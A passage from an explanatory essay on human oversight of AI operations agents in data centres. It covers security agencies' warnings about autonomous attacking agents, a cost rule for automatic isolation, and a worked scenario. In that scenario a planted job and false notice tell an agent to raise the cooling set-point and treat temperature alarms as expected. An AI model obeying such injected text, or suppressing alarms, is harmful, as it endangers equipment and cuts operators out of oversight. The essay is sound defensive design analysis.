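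Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency issued its own warning the same day. In bulletin passages quoted in Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme*, the agency's incident-response team says it directly observed cases in which several agents working in parallel compromised many systems within hours. The agents adapted their actions in seconds and worked continuously without needing a person, according to the agency's note as quoted in il Giornale's *L’allarme dell’Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale*.

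These warnings are good evidence that such attacks happen outside the laboratory, though neither agency compared automatic defence with a human team. Some of their advice still requires automation or more staff. The Swiss agency wants companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. A site left unattended from Friday evening to Monday morning can't do that unless software installs the updates or somebody works at the weekend. The Italian agency suggests considering disconnection when an update has to wait, and a machine can disconnect a system at any hour.

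### When to act without waiting

Fast containment also has a cost, because most alarms are false and an attacker can set one off deliberately to cause a shutdown. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, L the extra damage from waiting for a person during a real attack, and C the cost of an unnecessary isolation until a person lifts it. Automatic isolation is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

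With p = 1%, as for the fleet monitor in the earlier calculation, L must be more than 99 times C. If isolating one spare server for 20 minutes costs 50 euros, the software should act alone when waiting would cost more than 4,950 euros in a real attack, which is plausible if an intruder could reach the backups. If disconnecting the whole site costs 10,000 euros, the threshold is 990,000 euros. With a better monitor, at p = 50%, the damage from waiting only has to exceed the cost of isolation.

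The speed argument is therefore strongest for small, reversible containment steps. It does not justify letting an agent rebuild a server or rewrite control logic during an attack, because those changes can do lasting damage and an intruder may have planted the evidence that prompted them.

By 2018 an AI was directly controlling the cooling in Google's data centres within fixed limits, an early example of the same division in ordinary operation. Gamble and Gao reported that energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% within nine months, and that the system discarded low-confidence actions. Operators no longer approved each setting but still supervised the plant. Neither this project nor the later trials with Trane led to a published comparison of accidents with and without human approval, and neither used a language model that could read a ticket.

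### Four ways to involve a person

"Human oversight" can mean approving each action, supervising actions live, being on call or reviewing them afterwards. The evidence comes mostly from cockpits, refineries and coding, so applying it to operations agents requires some inference.

| Arrangement | Where the evidence supports it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Rare, irreversible actions that can wait, such as deleting a backup or turning off a protective device | Frequent requests, which people nearly always approve, and repairs that can't wait |
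| Supervising live | Short periods when somebody expects trouble, such as an agent's first week or a major change | Long quiet nights, and actions that take seconds |
| Being on call | Slow harm, or a problem that software has already contained | Intrusions that spread within minutes, and frequent false alarms |
| Reviewing afterwards | Small, reversible changes, and jobs that the agent has saved but not yet run | Anything irreversible before the review |

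An engineer who approves an agent's requests can do much better if each request shows the exact action and the source of each part of it, because the engineer can then check something besides the agent's explanation. The company can also send an occasional harmless test request that the engineer ought to refuse. If the engineer approves one in three of these, the company learns that its safeguard often fails, which it might not learn from a year of ordinary approvals.

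### The example night with an engineer 20 minutes away

Suppose the data centre has an on-call engineer who needs 20 minutes to wake up and log in. All times and temperatures here are illustrative. At 03:00 the planted job changes the set-point to 29 °C. The site has no hard limit on the set-point, so the hall warms from 23 °C by 0.1 °C a minute.

If the agent needs approval for the change, the request reaches the engineer's phone at 03:00, and the hall stays at 23 °C while the agent waits. At 03:20 the engineer reads that the change is for a sensor calibration. Nobody has booked a calibration, so an engineer who checks the maintenance calendar refuses. The delay does no harm here, so this action is a good candidate for an approval requirement.

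The hall reaches the alarm limit of 27 °C at 03:40. An engineer who is there only to answer alarms logs in at 04:00, when the hall is at 29 °C, which the servers can probably tolerate. But the false notice also included an instruction for the agent to treat temperature alarms as expected. If alarms go through the agent, it may suppress this one, and the hall would then stay at 29 °C from 04:00 until the staff arrive at 08:00. The alarm therefore has to go straight from separate sensors to the engineer's phone.

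An engineer awake in the control room could reverse the change within a minute of seeing it. But by 03:00, that engineer would have been on watch for nine hours with almost nothing happening, and might miss the change.

Twenty minutes is too long to wait when there is an intruder. If an attack as fast as Booz Allen's quickest reported run breaches the perimeter at 03:00 and immediately sets off an alarm, the intruder is inside the control network at 03:16, four minutes before the engineer logs in. The engineer then needs time to understand what has happened, and the operators Bainbridge described allowed 15 to 30 minutes for that on an ordinary day.

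Software could instead cut the link between the business network and the cooling controls at 03:01, leaving the local controller to hold the last approved set-point. If the alarm was false, the agent loses control of the cooling for about 20 minutes, which does very little harm. If it was genuine, the engineer starts work at 03:20 with the cooling still running and the intruder cut off from the controls.
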